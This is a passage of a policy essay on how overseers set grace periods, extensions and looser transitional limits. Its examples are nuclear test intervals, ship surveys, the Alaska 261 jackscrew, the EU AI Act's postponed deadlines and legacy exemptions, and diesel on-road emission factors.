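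The new rule is safe mainly because operators rarely use it. An allowance that reduces the consequences of missing a test could weaken the habits that keep missed tests rare. The NRC relied on the plants' records of missed tests, and on inspectors who read them, to detect any such decline. I think that was adequate for American reactors, which already had resident inspectors and decades of test records. It is a less reassuring model for a field where the overseer would first hear of a missed test from the company that missed it.

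Doubling the interval also has little effect on the risk from most equipment. In one NEI example, analysts doubled the failure probabilities of a plant's components, and only a few, such as emergency generators and certain pumps, significantly affected the plant's risk. Staff can reach and test those few quickly, so a sensible operator would use the long delay for unimportant equipment and test the important equipment at once. The rule leaves that choice to the risk evaluation. A stricter version could have named the important components and kept their 24-hour limit.

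### Plants that set their own intervals

Both rules treat the interval as fixed and limit how far an operator may depart from it. The NRC's *Notice of Availability of Technical Specification Improvement To Relocate Surveillance Frequencies* (2009) offered plants a way to move the intervals from the licence to a document that the operator controls. Under this Surveillance Frequency Control Program, an operator can lengthen an interval without prior NRC approval if it follows a method that NEI wrote and the licence requires.

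The Technical Specifications Task Force's *Transmittal of TSTF-IG-20-02* (2020), guidance from a joint group of reactor owners, describes how to lengthen a test interval. The operator picks a test and checks whether any earlier commitment forbids a change. The operator normally lengthens the interval one step at a time, for instance from monthly to quarterly or from quarterly to half-yearly. Before the operator can lengthen it again, the equipment must have passed at least three tests in a row at the present interval, or two if that interval is longer than six months.

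Analysts then estimate how much the change would raise the frequency of core damage and of a large early release of radioactive material. The limits for a single change are an increase of 1 in a million per year for core damage and 1 in 10 million per year for a large early release. The combined increase from all interval changes at the plant must stay below ten times those limits. The analysts vary their assumptions to test how sensitive the result is to them, and a panel from several disciplines approves the change, shortens it or rejects it. Afterwards the operator monitors the test results and periodically reassesses the interval.

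The limit on total added risk controls accumulation much better than the old 3.25 cap, which limited lateness test by test and ignored what the equipment was for. The new limit covers the whole plant, so it counts the combined effect of many small changes that each look harmless. However, it depends on the failure rates in the model, which may be wrong in the same direction for many components. The requirement for several passes in a row partly makes up for this, because the operator has to see how the equipment behaves at one interval before moving to the next.

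NEI's *NRC Grants Plants Flexibility in Maintenance Checks* reported that more than 80% of operating plants had adopted the program. It also described a dispute at the Byron plant in Illinois, where the NRC had found a violation because the operator changed intervals without also using the general federal procedure for plant changes. The NRC eventually accepted that the program's own procedure was enough. Otherwise, by NEI's count, operators would have had to put more than 270 interval changes, 14 of them at Byron, through the general procedure as well.

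### One-time extensions

The NEI method was written for permanent changes, and operators who needed only a single postponement kept asking the NRC for licence amendments, even though the intervals were no longer in the licence. In April 2020, with the pandemic disrupting work schedules, the Technical Specifications Task Force proposed using the same method for one-time extensions. It sent the guidance to the NRC for information rather than approval, arguing that the method was already flexible enough.

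Some of the reasons it lists for an extension are hard to fault, such as a broken part that prevents the test until somebody repairs it. Others are closer to convenience. An operator might want to move a test out of a refuelling shutdown because other work is scheduled then. Or it might choose a one-time extension over a permanent one because, if the equipment later failed, a permanent extension could lead to "undesirable results" when the NRC graded the seriousness of the failure.

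The guidance also loosens several of the method's limits. The new interval need not be the next step up, and the panel may approve an extension without the usual run of passed tests if it has a technical justification. Analysts count the added risk only for the time the extension lasts. When it ends, they may remove that risk from the plant's running total.

Removing it is logical, since a danger that has passed no longer adds to the present risk. But a plant that extended one test after another would show a low total throughout, and an inspector who looked only at the total would miss the pattern. A running count of one-time extensions over the past few years would reveal it with little effort. The task force expects plants to need extra administrative controls, but their purpose is to make sure the operator returns to the normal interval.

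The extensions can also be combined. The Technical Specifications Task Force states that an operator who is already delaying a missed test under SR 3.0.3 may extend the delay with a one-time change, if it meets the conditions of both. If an operator did a 24-month test in January 2020, the next is due by July 2022, including the margin. An operator who overlooks that test and discovers the mistake in August 2022 may in principle wait until August 2024, and a one-time change could move the date again. The operator would have to justify the later steps with risk evaluations, and testing at the "first reasonable opportunity" should normally mean testing much earlier. Even so, the rules set no single numerical limit on the total time since the last pass.

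### Ships keep their original dates

The International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) has a simpler way to stop delays from accumulating. A cargo ship's main safety certificates last up to five years, and surveyors inspect the ship every year, up to three months before or after the certificate's anniversary. Two consecutive surveys can therefore be up to 18 months apart, a wider margin than the NRC's, but a late survey does not move the next anniversary. After four surveys, the ship is at most three months behind its original schedule, while the reactor operator in the earlier example is a year behind.

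When a ship's certificate is about to expire and the ship is not in a port where it can be surveyed, the country whose flag it flies may extend the certificate by up to three months. The extension covers only the voyage to the port of survey, and the ship may not leave that port without a new certificate. Ships on short voyages may get an extension of up to one month. In both cases, the next five-year period is counted from the original expiry date, so an extension does not delay later renewals.

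If an operator does a test late and the date of the next one doesn't change, the two tests may be close together, and the second may reveal little. For a reactor pump, the second test can cause unnecessary wear. For AI evaluations, it mostly takes up staff time and computing, so fixed dates seem the better default, with a fresh interval only when the overseer has decided on one.

### Alaska Airlines flight 261

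On 31 January 2000, Alaska Airlines flight 261 crashed into the Pacific off California, killing all 88 people on board. The aeroplane, a McDonnell Douglas MD-83, adjusted the angle of its horizontal tail with a jackscrew, a long steel screw turning in a softer metal nut. The nut's threads wore away until they failed, and the pilots lost control. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) traced the maintenance history in its accident report AAR-02/01.

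Mechanics lubricated the jackscrew to slow its wear, and at longer intervals they measured its end play, the small movement between screw and nut that shows how much the threads have worn. The airline lengthened both intervals between 1985 and 1996. Where the limit was in months, the NTSB estimated the equivalent flight hours from how much the aeroplanes were flying at the time.

| Year | Interval for lubrication | Interval for the end-play check |
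|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 700 flight hours | 5,000 flight hours |
| 1987 | 500 flight hours | no change |
| 1988 | 1,000 flight hours | 26 months (about 6,400 flight hours) |
| 1991 | 1,200 flight hours | no change |
| 1994 | 1,600 flight hours | no change |
| 1996 | 8 months (about 2,550 flight hours) | 30 months (about 9,550 flight hours) |

Most of these steps came from changes to Alaska's general maintenance schedule, not from decisions about the jackscrew. Airlines group hundreds of maintenance tasks into packages called A, B and C checks. In 1988 Alaska abolished the B check and distributed its tasks among the other checks, which doubled the lubrication interval. It lengthened the interval between A checks in 1991 and 1994, and between C checks in 1996, so the jackscrew tasks in those checks were also done less often. In the last lubrication step, Alaska gave that task its own limit in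 months, after McDonnell Douglas had lengthened its recommended interval. The FAA approved the extensions.

The NTSB found that insufficient lubrication caused the excessive wear. It listed both extended intervals, and the FAA's approval of them, as contributing causes. Longer gaps between lubrications made it more likely that one missed or poor lubrication would lead to dangerous wear, and longer gaps between end-play checks let the wear continue to failure without a chance to detect it. The NTSB also concluded that the airline should have supported the longer end-play interval with adequate technical data but had not. It listed the lack of a fail-safe device to prevent a catastrophe if the threads failed as another contributing cause.

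Mechanics had last measured the end play in September 1997, and the next check was due in March 2000, two months after the crash. The aeroplane had flown nearly 9,000 hours since the 1997 check. Mechanics would have measured the end play again at 5,000 hours under the 1985 interval, or by November 1999 under the 1988 interval. The manufacturer recommended a check at 30 months or roughly 7,000 flight hours, whichever came first, but the airline had kept only the 30-month limit. As its aeroplanes flew more each month, more wear built up between checks.

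Several of the limits in the nuclear rules had no equivalent here. Nobody had to show that the jackscrew had performed well at one interval before moving to the next, or estimate the risk for this part separately from the package it belonged to. Nobody tracked the combined risk of the changes either, although in the same year the airline lengthened both the lubrication interval and the interval for the check that would reveal bad lubrication. Either change might have been tolerable without the other. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the airline and the FAA, since the nuclear program dates from 2009, but in 1996 operators of American reactors still needed a licence amendment to lengthen the interval of a specific test.

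A risk calculation alone might not have prevented the accident. Engineers expected the nut to wear by about a thousandth of an inch per 1,000 flight hours, and at that rate even 9,550 hours between checks would have looked safe. The nut on the accident aeroplane wore roughly ten times as fast. The method engineers use for cracks would have worked better because it assumes the damage exists. They would have had to work out how long the wear on a badly lubricated jackscrew nut takes to go from detectable to dangerous, and schedule at least two checks within that time.

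The jackscrew also had no backup, and backups are part of why late tests at reactors are tolerable. NEI's case for the longer delay was partly that parallel equipment can usually do the job of whatever has missed its test. A 25% margin is a small concession for one of two pumps, but it needs much better evidence for a part whose failure brings down the aeroplane. An operator who cannot provide that evidence should do the test on time.

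## Grace periods for systems already in use

The rules on late reactor tests mostly concern equipment that has passed the same test before. When an overseer adopts a new requirement, it has to decide on a first deadline for systems that have never met it. It can set a fixed date or count the grace period from when the test is ready. It can give legacy systems the same deadline as new ones, a later one, or none. It can postpone the duty itself, or make the duty binding right away but postpone enforcement. If it exempts legacy systems, it must also decide how much an owner can change one before the exemption ends.

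The EU's AI Act illustrates almost all these choices. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties start on different dates. Lawmakers moved several of those dates in July 2026, days before the duties for high-risk systems were due to begin.

### A date that waits for the standards

The Act has two main groups of high-risk systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring. Annex I lists existing product laws, and AI that serves a safety function in a product covered by those laws, such as a medical device, can count as high-risk. Providers, the companies that put these systems on the market, must manage risks, check training data, keep logs and make human oversight possible, among other things. These requirements were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2027 for Annex I systems.

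A provider can comply with the Act without using a technical standard, but a standard makes compliance much easier. For example, the Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy but does not give a number. If a provider follows a standard that the European Commission has formally accepted, authorities presume that the provider meets the duties that the standard covers.

By late 2025 these standards were behind schedule. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), the proposal mentioned in the first section, would have delayed the high-risk duties until the Commission decided that enough support was available, such as standards, common specifications or its own guidelines. The duties would have applied six months after that decision for Annex III and twelve months after it for Annex I. If no decision came in time, they would have applied on the backstop dates of 2 December 2027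 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I.

If the Commission had made its decision on 1 December 2026, the duties would have started on 1 June 2027 for recruitment software, six months before its backstop, and on 1 December 2027 for medical devices, eight months before theirs. A decision after 2 June 2027 would not have changed the start date for recruitment software, because the backstop would have come first.

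The main argument for this design is that a conditional date adjusts if the standards are ready earlier or later than expected. A fixed date relies on a forecast of when the test will be ready, and the EU's first forecast was wrong.

The main argument against a movable date is that companies can't plan around a date they don't know. A recruitment software company, for example, might have had only six months' notice. The law firm Kennedys expected disputes about what had to be in place before the Commission could make its decision, and about what would follow if the standards covered only some of the duties. It also summarises a joint opinion in which the EU's data protection authorities warned that movable dates can undermine legal certainty and may affect fundamental rights.

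The conditional design also gave companies an incentive to delay the standards. Companies send experts to the committees that write European standards, and a slow committee would have postponed those companies' own deadlines. The backstop limited how much they could gain from delay but did not remove the incentive.

### Why the EU returned to fixed dates

As adopted, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) does not tie the start dates to a Commission decision. The duties apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I, the backstop dates in the proposal. Lawmakers therefore chose the longest delay the proposal allowed, 16 months for Annex III and 12 months for Annex I, and removed the possibility of an earlier start.

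The recital that explains the new dates attributes the postponement to standards and national authorities not being ready on time. It gives no separate reason for dropping the conditional mechanism, but the objections about legal certainty are the most likely explanation. With a fixed date, a company facing a fine also can't argue that the Commission declared the standards ready too soon.

The EU probably lost little by giving up the possibility of an earlier start. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) describes the state of the work on 10 July 2026, about three weeks before the original deadline. European member states had approved one standard, on quality management, in the formal vote. Drafts on risk management, cybersecurity, logging and taxonomy were still out for public comment, and those on bias and data quality were not due for comment until September. After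 a standard is published, the Commission must also accept it before companies can use it to demonstrate compliance. The Commission would have had to accept enough of the standards by June 2027 to bring the Annex III date forward.

The missing standards are a reason for some postponement, but the same problem could recur at the new date. If important standards are still missing in December 2027, the EU will have to enforce the duties without them or amend the law again. According to the recital, the Commission should have supporting measures in place in due time, but the recital sets no penalty if it does not.

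The European Commission argued that applying the duties without standards would raise costs and slow innovation. It estimated that the whole package of amendments could save €297 million to €433 million. It did not carry out a new impact assessment, saying that no policy options could "meaningfully be tested and compared".

This is hard to accept because lawmakers had several obvious options. They could have chosen an earlier fixed date, postponed only the fines, or postponed only the duties that need a standard. A company doesn't need a European standard to keep logs or to name a person who can overrule its software. The data protection authorities suggested something close to the third option, inviting lawmakers to keep the original timeline for certain duties, such as transparency.

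The delay does not change the requirements, but that does not help someone rejected by a faulty recruitment system during the extra 16 months. The Commission in effect quantified the savings from waiting but not the harm, so its proposal contains only half of the comparison in the first section's formula.

The amendment's timing was also a problem. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) gives 24 July as the publication date, and the amendment entered into force three days later, six days before the original Annex III deadline. Until then the old deadline was still law, so careful providers had to spend money preparing for it, which those that bet on a postponement saved. After this experience, fewer providers may prepare on time for the next deadline.

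The amendment also includes a transition period for assessment bodies. According to its recitals, bodies that already certify products under certain EU laws may, under certain conditions, assess high-risk AI systems for 18 months without being designated under the AI Act. That period ends in late January 2028, about six months before the duties for AI in products begin. It should help manufacturers that want an early assessment, but the bodies will need to be designated by the time those duties begin.

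### Legacy systems and the change that ends an exemption

Postponing the duties affects new systems for a limited time, but the EU's rules for systems already on the market can make the effect last much longer. Under Article 111 of the EU's amended Act, a high-risk system already on the market when the duties start does not have to meet them unless its design later changes significantly. The recitals call this a grace period, but it has no end date for systems that only private companies use, so "grandfathering" is a better word in that case. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

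The stricter treatment of public authorities seems reasonable, since people can rarely choose a different tax office. Lawmakers kept the 2030 date when they postponed the general duties, so public authorities now have two years and eight months after the Annex III date to bring their legacy systems into compliance, instead of the original four years.

The cut-off for private systems did move. The original Act counted systems as legacy if they were on the market before 2 August 2026, but the cut-off is now the date on which the high-risk duties start. A recruitment system first sold in October 2027 would have had to comply from its first day under the original dates, but now may never have to. A 16-month delay can therefore leave unassessed systems in use for many years. Kennedys reports that the data protection authorities had warned about this combination of postponement and grandfathering.

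The exemption also covers units sold after the cut-off. If a provider lawfully puts one unit of a system on the market before then, it can keep selling the same type and model without additional certification, as long as the design stays unchanged. This keeps identical mass-produced machines under the same rules, but it also means that one early sale of a software system can exempt thousands of later ones.

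The original Act's recitals equate a significant change with a "substantial modification", which is either a change that the provider did not plan for in the system's initial conformity assessment and that affects its compliance, or a change to the system's intended purpose. This definition fits legacy systems badly, because many have never had a conformity assessment and may not comply with the new requirements even before a change.

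Some changes are easy to classify. Translating the menus of a credit-scoring system does not change its design significantly, while selling the system to screen job applicants changes its purpose. Replacing the general-purpose model inside the system with a newer one is harder to classify. The menus and purpose stay the same, but the system may make different decisions about the same applicants. The replacement should probably count as a significant change, because the old service record provides little evidence about the new model's errors.

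In November 2025 the Commission was preparing guidelines on substantial modification. They will matter more for AI than similar guidance does for trucks, because software companies change their products constantly. Strict guidelines could end most exemptions within a few years of the deadline, while loose ones could let a provider replace a system piece by piece and keep its exemption. The provider is usually the first to judge whether a change is substantial, and it has a financial reason to call the change minor.

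The exemption does not extend to practices that the Act bans. The amendment adds a ban on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. It covers systems meant for this purpose, as well as systems whose provider lacks reasonable safeguards when such output is foreseeable and reproducible. The ban applies to both old and new systems from 2 December 2026, about four months after the amendment entered into force. A short deadline for all systems makes sense because the harm is severe and safeguards such as output filters already exist.

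### Duties without enforcement

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), EU duties for providers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, began on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission's powers to enforce them began a year later. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

Delaying enforcement has an advantage over delaying the duty itself, because a company's lawyers and engineers have to take a duty seriously once it is law, and business customers can ask for proof of compliance. A provider that does nothing during the year will be badly prepared when enforcement starts. The website describes the year as time for providers to work with the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

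But the Commission also could not use its powers to request information and get access to models until August 2026. During the first year, when information about early problems would have been most useful, it depended on what providers chose to tell it. Postponing the fines but allowing information requests would have given providers much the same relief and left the Commission better informed.

South Korea postponed only the fines under its AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026. The government announced that it would not impose them for at least a year. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), so a large developer gains little from the postponement. The end date is open, and the officials who set the grace period can extend it without a new law. This makes mistakes easier to correct but gives companies less reason to believe that the deadline will hold.

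Illinois Senate Bill 315 takes another approach and sets a separate date for audits, which begin in 2028. This helps when auditors are scarce, because the duties that developers can meet alone can take effect before there are enough auditors to check them. But until the audits start, outsiders have to rely mostly on what developers say about themselves.

### Marking AI-generated content

The EU's shortest grace period for legacy systems is for a fairly simple technical change. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a machine-readable way. New systems have had to comply since 2 August 2026, while systems already on the market by then have until 2 December. The Commission had proposed a six-month grace period, which lawmakers cut to four. COBALT's *Digital omnibus on AI* notes that the Commission has published guidelines on the transparency duties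 and that there is a voluntary code of practice on marking, so providers have more help than they do with the high-risk duties.

The table shows what applies in October 2026.

| Duty | New systems | Systems already on the market | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original bans | 2 February 2025 | Same date | In force |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 for models released before August 2025 | In force and enforceable for newer models |
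| Marking of AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 | In force for new systems only |
| Bans on generating intimate images without consent and child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 | Same date | Not yet in force |
| High-risk uses (Annex III) | 2 December 2027 | Exempt until a significant design change; 2 August 2030 for public authorities | Not yet in force |
| High-risk AI in products (Annex I) | 2 August 2028 | Exempt until a significant design change; 2 August 2030 for public authorities | Not yet in force |

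The grace periods broadly vary with the type of harm and the difficulty of complying. The high-risk row is the exception, because a legacy system that decides who gets a loan can stay exempt indefinitely, while a legacy image generator has four months to add a mark.

### When it makes sense to spare an old system

Steven Shavell's *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering* (2008) examines when exemptions like these are justified. People who complied with an old rule have often spent money on something durable. They can't recover that money if the rule changes, and meeting the new rule costs extra. The overseer should require the change only if the additional reduction in harm is worth more than the additional cost. A safety feature can therefore be worth requiring in a new system but not in an old one.

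In a hypothetical example, a safety feature prevents €500,000 of harm a year and costs €1 million to build into a new system or €3 million to add to an old one. A new system that will run for eight years should have the feature, because it would prevent €4 million of harm. An old system with four years left should not, because the feature would prevent only €2 million of harm. Adding the feature to an old system breaks even after six years, so an old system with eight years left should have it.

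A system's remaining life matters more in this calculation than its age. An overseer could therefore exempt existing systems for a fixed period, say five years. Owners of systems that will be retired sooner would avoid a wasteful conversion, while owners of longer-lived systems would have to convert or replace them. The EU's 2030 deadline for public authorities works roughly like this. The efficiency argument supports the EU's open-ended exemption for private systems only if most of those systems will soon be retired or changed anyway.

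A provider can often add logging or a human check to software for much less than it costs to rebuild a power station, and then send the change to every customer at once. This weakens the case for permanently exempting existing systems. Retrofitting is harder when the problem lies in the training data, because the provider may have to train the model again.

### How an exemption keeps old systems in use

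An exemption also changes how long a system stays in use. Robert Stavins's *Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation* (2006) surveys rules that set stricter standards for newer plants, cars or equipment, and gives three reasons for their popularity. Installing new technology during construction is often cheaper than retrofitting it, changing the rules midway seems unfair, and existing companies can lobby but future ones can't. But these rules also make replacing old equipment more expensive relative to keeping it. Owners then replace it later, and pollution can end up higher than it would have been without the rule.

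In a second invented example, an employer pays €300,000 a year for an old recruitment system that makes many errors. A new, more accurate system would cost €250,000 a year, so the employer would switch if the rules stayed the same. The overseer then adopts a requirement that adds €80,000 a year to the cost of new systems and exempts old ones. The new system now costs €330,000, so the employer keeps the old one, and applicants face more errors than they would have without the requirement. If the requirement also added €80,000 to the cost of the old system, the old system would cost €380,000 and the employer would switch.

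An exemption that ends when the design changes discourages upgrades. The US Clean Air Act set stricter standards for new power plants and for old ones after major modifications, so an owner who improved an old plant risked losing its exemption. A provider that discovers bias in a legacy recruitment system might likewise avoid retraining it, because the retrained system could need a full conformity assessment. The overseer could reduce this problem by letting providers repair a known danger without losing the exemption, if they report the repair and test its effects. That would be better than discouraging repairs, though providers would be tempted to label ordinary upgrades as safety fixes.

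### Trucks bought early, and models released early

Buyers who know that a stricter standard is coming can also buy before it takes effect. In the United States, heavy-truck engines from model year 2007 had to meet a soot limit of 0.01 grams per horsepower-hour, a tenth of the previous limit. The necessary equipment made new trucks more expensive, while older trucks could stay on the road. In *Anticipation and Environmental Regulation* (2018), Katherine Rittenhouse and Matthew Zaragoza-Watkins found that truck sales spiked just before new emission standards took effect and slumped afterwards, a pattern known as pre-buying.

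The slump suggests that buyers mostly moved purchases forward and did not buy more trucks overall. But the effect on pollution lasts much longer than the spike. If every truck emits as much soot as its limit allows, one bought under the old standard emits as much as ten new ones for as long as it stays in service. Comparing only the months just before and after the deadline would also be misleading, because part of the temporary slump would look like a lasting effect of the standard.

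AI providers could respond to a deadline in the same way, though this is an inference from the truck market and the wording of the EU rules, and no one has shown it for AI. A provider planning to launch a credit-scoring system in early 2028 would save the cost of a conformity assessment by selling one unit in November 2027. In one respect, the incentive is stronger than it was for trucks. Truck buyers had to tie up money in every truck they bought early to escape the standard, whereas one early sale of an AI system can exempt all later copies. A rushed launch might also leave less time for the provider's own tests.

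Other factors weaken the incentive to release early. The provider has to keep the design largely unchanged to stay exempt, and an AI system that can't be substantially improved soon falls behind its competitors. If the system depends on another company's general-purpose model, that company may withdraw the model and force a change. Large customers may also insist on an assessed system even when the law doesn't require one. Early release is therefore most attractive for specialised software that rarely changes, and much less attractive for frontier models, which developers replace within months.

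The simplest way to prevent early release is to set the cut-off for legacy systems at the date when the overseer announces the rule, so that providers gain nothing by rushing afterwards. A provider that launches after the announcement would get no exemption, but would still have until the general deadline to comply. This would be harsh if the final rule differed a lot from the announced one, since providers would have designed their systems for the wrong requirements. Giving every exemption an end date would be less harsh. If exemptions expired after three years, a provider could still gain by releasing early, but only for that long.

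## Looser pass marks and conditions during the transition

The provider of a legacy recruitment system can keep selling it to private companies in the EU without taking on any of the AI Act's high-risk duties. An overseer who wants to require more without stopping the system can apply the new test now with a looser pass mark for a few years, or keep the new pass mark and demand compensating measures until the system meets it. The EU has used a looser pass mark for diesel cars and conditions for medical devices, and shipping regulators have set conditions for old oil tankers.

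### An on-road test for diesel cars

Since September 2014, the EU has limited emissions of nitrogen oxides (NOx), a group of harmful gases, from new diesel models to 80 milligrams per kilometre (mg/km). For the first three years, manufacturers had to meet this limit only in a laboratory. According to the European Commission's *Clean Mobility*, diesel cars that passed the laboratory test emitted 700 to 800 mg/km on average in real driving. Some manufacturers had programmed their cars to recognise the test and clean the exhaust properly only then.

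The Commission had set up a working group in 2011 to develop an on-road test. A tester attaches portable measuring equipment to the exhaust and drives the car on public roads. The highest permitted result is the laboratory limit multiplied by a "conformity factor", so a factor of 2.1 raises a limit of 80 mg/km to 168 mg/km. The car has to meet this limit over the whole trip and over the urban part alone, according to DieselNet's *EU*.

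The EU introduced the test in steps. Each step applied first to new models and later to every new car sold, including models already in production.

| Step | Conformity factor | NOx allowed on the road | New models from | All new cars from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | none | no limit | April 2016 | not applicable |
| Euro 6d-TEMP | 2.1 | 168 mg/km | September 2017 | September 2019 |
| Euro 6d, as first adopted | 1.5 | 120 mg/km | January 2020 | January 2021 |
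| Euro 6d, as applied | 1.43 | 114 mg/km | January 2020 | January 2021 |
| Euro 6e | 1.10 | 88 mg/km | September 2023 | September 2024 |

The factor of 1.5 never took effect, because the Commission lowered it to 1.43 in 2018.

The looser limit of 168 mg/km still required most of the improvement to 80 mg/km straight away, because it was less than a quarter of what diesel cars had been emitting. A car driven 15,000 km a year emits about 11 kg of NOx at 750 mg/km, 2.5 kg at 168 and 1.2 kg at 80. If the EU had insisted on 80 mg/km and postponed the on-road test until manufacturers were ready, new models could have kept emitting far more than 168 mg/km in the meantime.

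By 2019, the Commission reported that the latest diesel cars emitted 20 to 60 mg/km. That figure excludes older cars and comes from the institution that designed the test, but DieselNet also credits the test with forcing manufacturers to fit more robust exhaust treatment.

A model approved at the looser limit of 168 mg/km has to meet only that limit throughout its normal life, even after the transition ends. A car sold in 2020 can therefore lawfully emit twice the laboratory limit for as long as it stays on the road.

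### Measurement error and extra time

A looser pass mark can allow for measurement error or give manufacturers time to improve their products. The conformity factor of 2.1 did both. Measurement error justifies a margin while instruments remain imprecise, but the allowance that gives manufacturers time should end once they have had a fair chance to adapt.

According to its recitals, the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2016/646* (2016) used two steps to let manufacturers "gradually adapt". The final step would require full compliance with 80 mg/km, plus a margin for the portable equipment. By this account, the first step's 168 mg/km consisted of the 80 mg limit, 40 mg for measurement error and 48 mg to give manufacturers time to adapt.

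In 2019 the Commission explained the factor differently, saying that 2.1 reflected both the statistical uncertainty of the test procedure and the error of the equipment, while 1.5 reflected only the equipment error. The original explanation is more convincing, because traffic, hills and weather were no more predictable after January 2020 than before, so a margin for them should not have had an expiry date set years in advance. The Commission simplified the calculation of results in 2018, which may have removed some of the uncertainty, but nobody could have counted on that in 2016.

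The margin for measurement error is also a policy choice. The EU set its pass mark above the legal limit, unlike the cautious waste-water inspector in the first section. A car that actually emits 80 mg/km, the legal limit, still passes if the equipment reads up to 34 mg/km too high, because the pass mark is 114 mg/km. But a car that actually emits 114 mg/km would also pass about half the time, assuming readings are as likely to be too high as too low. To be confident that every passing car met the legal limit, the EU would have needed a pass mark of about 46 mg/km.

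The measurement margin should shrink as instruments improve, and the Commission promised to review it every year. Its Joint Research Centre estimated in 2020 that a margin of 0.32 was enough. In 2021 it lowered the estimate to 0.23, which would have meant a limit of 98 mg/km. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Clean Mobility*, the later estimate drew on more than 550 tests. But the annual reviews didn't oblige anyone to change the legal margin, which stayed at 0.43 until September 2023 for new models and a year longer for other new cars.

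The Commission finally cut the margin to 0.10, well below 0.23. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2023/443* (2023) cites the scientists' reports but adds that a lower margin should come with a new method for calculating results, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Politics may also have played a part, since Agence Europe's *European Commission wants to review conformity factor in type approval* reported that the European Parliament had requested the very low margins.

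Besides the conformity factor, the rules allowed emissions to be 60% higher when the air temperature was between 30°C and 35°C (Dornoff, 2022, *Euro 6e*). Combined with the factor of 1.43, this allowed about 183 mg/km on a hot day, more than the headline limit of the earlier, looser step. The EU ended the extra allowance at those temperatures for new models in January 2025 and for all new cars a year later. How loose a transitional pass mark is depends on all the allowances multiplied together.

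### Who may loosen a pass mark

The cities of Paris, Brussels and Madrid challenged the conformity factors in court. They wanted to restrict polluting cars in their streets and argued that the Commission had no right to accept emissions above the legal limit.

The cities won on 13 December 2018 (General Court of the European Union, *The General Court upholds the actions brought by the cities of Paris*, 2018). The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, had set the 80 mg limit in legislation, and the Commission had power only over the procedures for applying it. The court held that the limit was an essential element of that legislation, that it also applied to real driving, and that the Commission could not change it by multiplying it by a factor. The judges also found that, even if technical constraints justified some adjustment, this one was so large that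 nobody could tell whether a car that passed the test met the standard.

The court annulled only the on-road limits and left the test itself in place. It also gave the EU a grace period, during which the limits would remain valid for twelve months after the deadline for an appeal passed or, if someone appealed, after the appeal failed. Ending them at once would have created uncertainty about the rules for new cars.

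The Commission, Germany and Hungary appealed. The Commission argued that the factors only helped to verify laboratory results on the road and left the emission limit unchanged. This is hard to reconcile with its own explanation that part of the factor was meant to give manufacturers time. Permission to emit more until 2020 changes what the limit requires, unlike a margin for instrument error, which can help to check compliance.

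On 13 January 2022, the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, set the judgment aside because the cities' challenge was inadmissible. A city can challenge an EU regulation of this kind only if the regulation directly affects its legal position. The General Court had thought that EU law stopped cities from restricting cars that had passed the test. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice sets aside the judgment of the General Court* (2022), the law stopped member states from blocking the sale and registration of approved cars, but it did not stop cities from limiting local traffic to protect the environment.

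The cities lost the case but learned that they could still restrict the cars. The Court of Justice did not decide whether the Commission had the power to set the factors. Because the appeal succeeded, the annulment never took effect.

Although the General Court's judgment no longer stands, its reasoning suggests a sensible way to divide the work. Technical experts are best placed to estimate measurement error and revise the estimate as instruments improve. The legislature that set the limit should decide how much longer people should breathe dirty air so that manufacturers can adapt, because that is a political question. A single conformity factor obscures this political decision by combining it with the technical estimate. Publishing the allowance for measurement error separately from the allowance for adaptation would let each institution decide its own part and make it harder to extend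 the extra time by calling it measurement error.

### A fixed end date or better instruments

While the appeal was pending, the Commission asked Parliament and the Council to put the factors into legislation. Its June 2019 proposal, reproduced in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), kept them at 2.1 and 1.43 to avoid burdening manufacturers that had already designed cars around them. The proposal would have let the Commission lower the factors each year as measurement improved.

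The European Parliament voted 485 to 169 for amendments to the proposal that would have abolished the factors by 30 September 2022, according to its *Real Driving Emissions (RDE)* (2020). After that, a car would have had to record 80 mg/km or less on the road, with no margin.

The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2020) describes the Council's disagreement with Parliament before a further round of talks. The Council wanted to bring the factor as close to 1 as science allowed but objected to a fixed end date because portable equipment was still much less accurate than laboratory equipment. It had offered a lower margin and yearly reviews. Parliament was willing to move the date but insisted on one before the next generation of emission standards. DieselNet reports that the two sides had still not agreed in April 2021.

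The Council was right that an end date does not make an instrument more accurate. With no margin, a car that truly emits 80 mg/km would fail about half its tests, so manufacturers would have to aim well below the limit to pass reliably. But the latest diesels could probably have done this, since they already emitted 20 to 60 mg/km by the Commission's figures. Abolishing the margin would probably have cost manufacturers of new models much less than in 2017, which weakens the Council's case.

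The Commission eventually lowered the margin through the procedure that the General Court had criticised, so it did not have to settle its dispute with Parliament first. A committee of member states approved Euro 6e in July 2022, and the Commission adopted it in February 2023.

Manufacturers could declare that models already on sale met Euro 6e, without repeating the approval tests. This is reasonable when the new pass mark applies to an existing test, because the manufacturer should already have results to compare with it. However, the reliability of these declarations depends on how well they are checked. Euro 6e requires manufacturers to give independent testers the data they need to test cars in use. If a tester finds a car over the limit, the manufacturer faces the same corrective procedure as if the approval authority had found the problem.

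### Conditions for older medical devices

A looser pass mark suits products whose performance can be measured and improved in steps. It would have been less useful for Europe's medical devices in 2023, because many manufacturers could not get their devices assessed at all.

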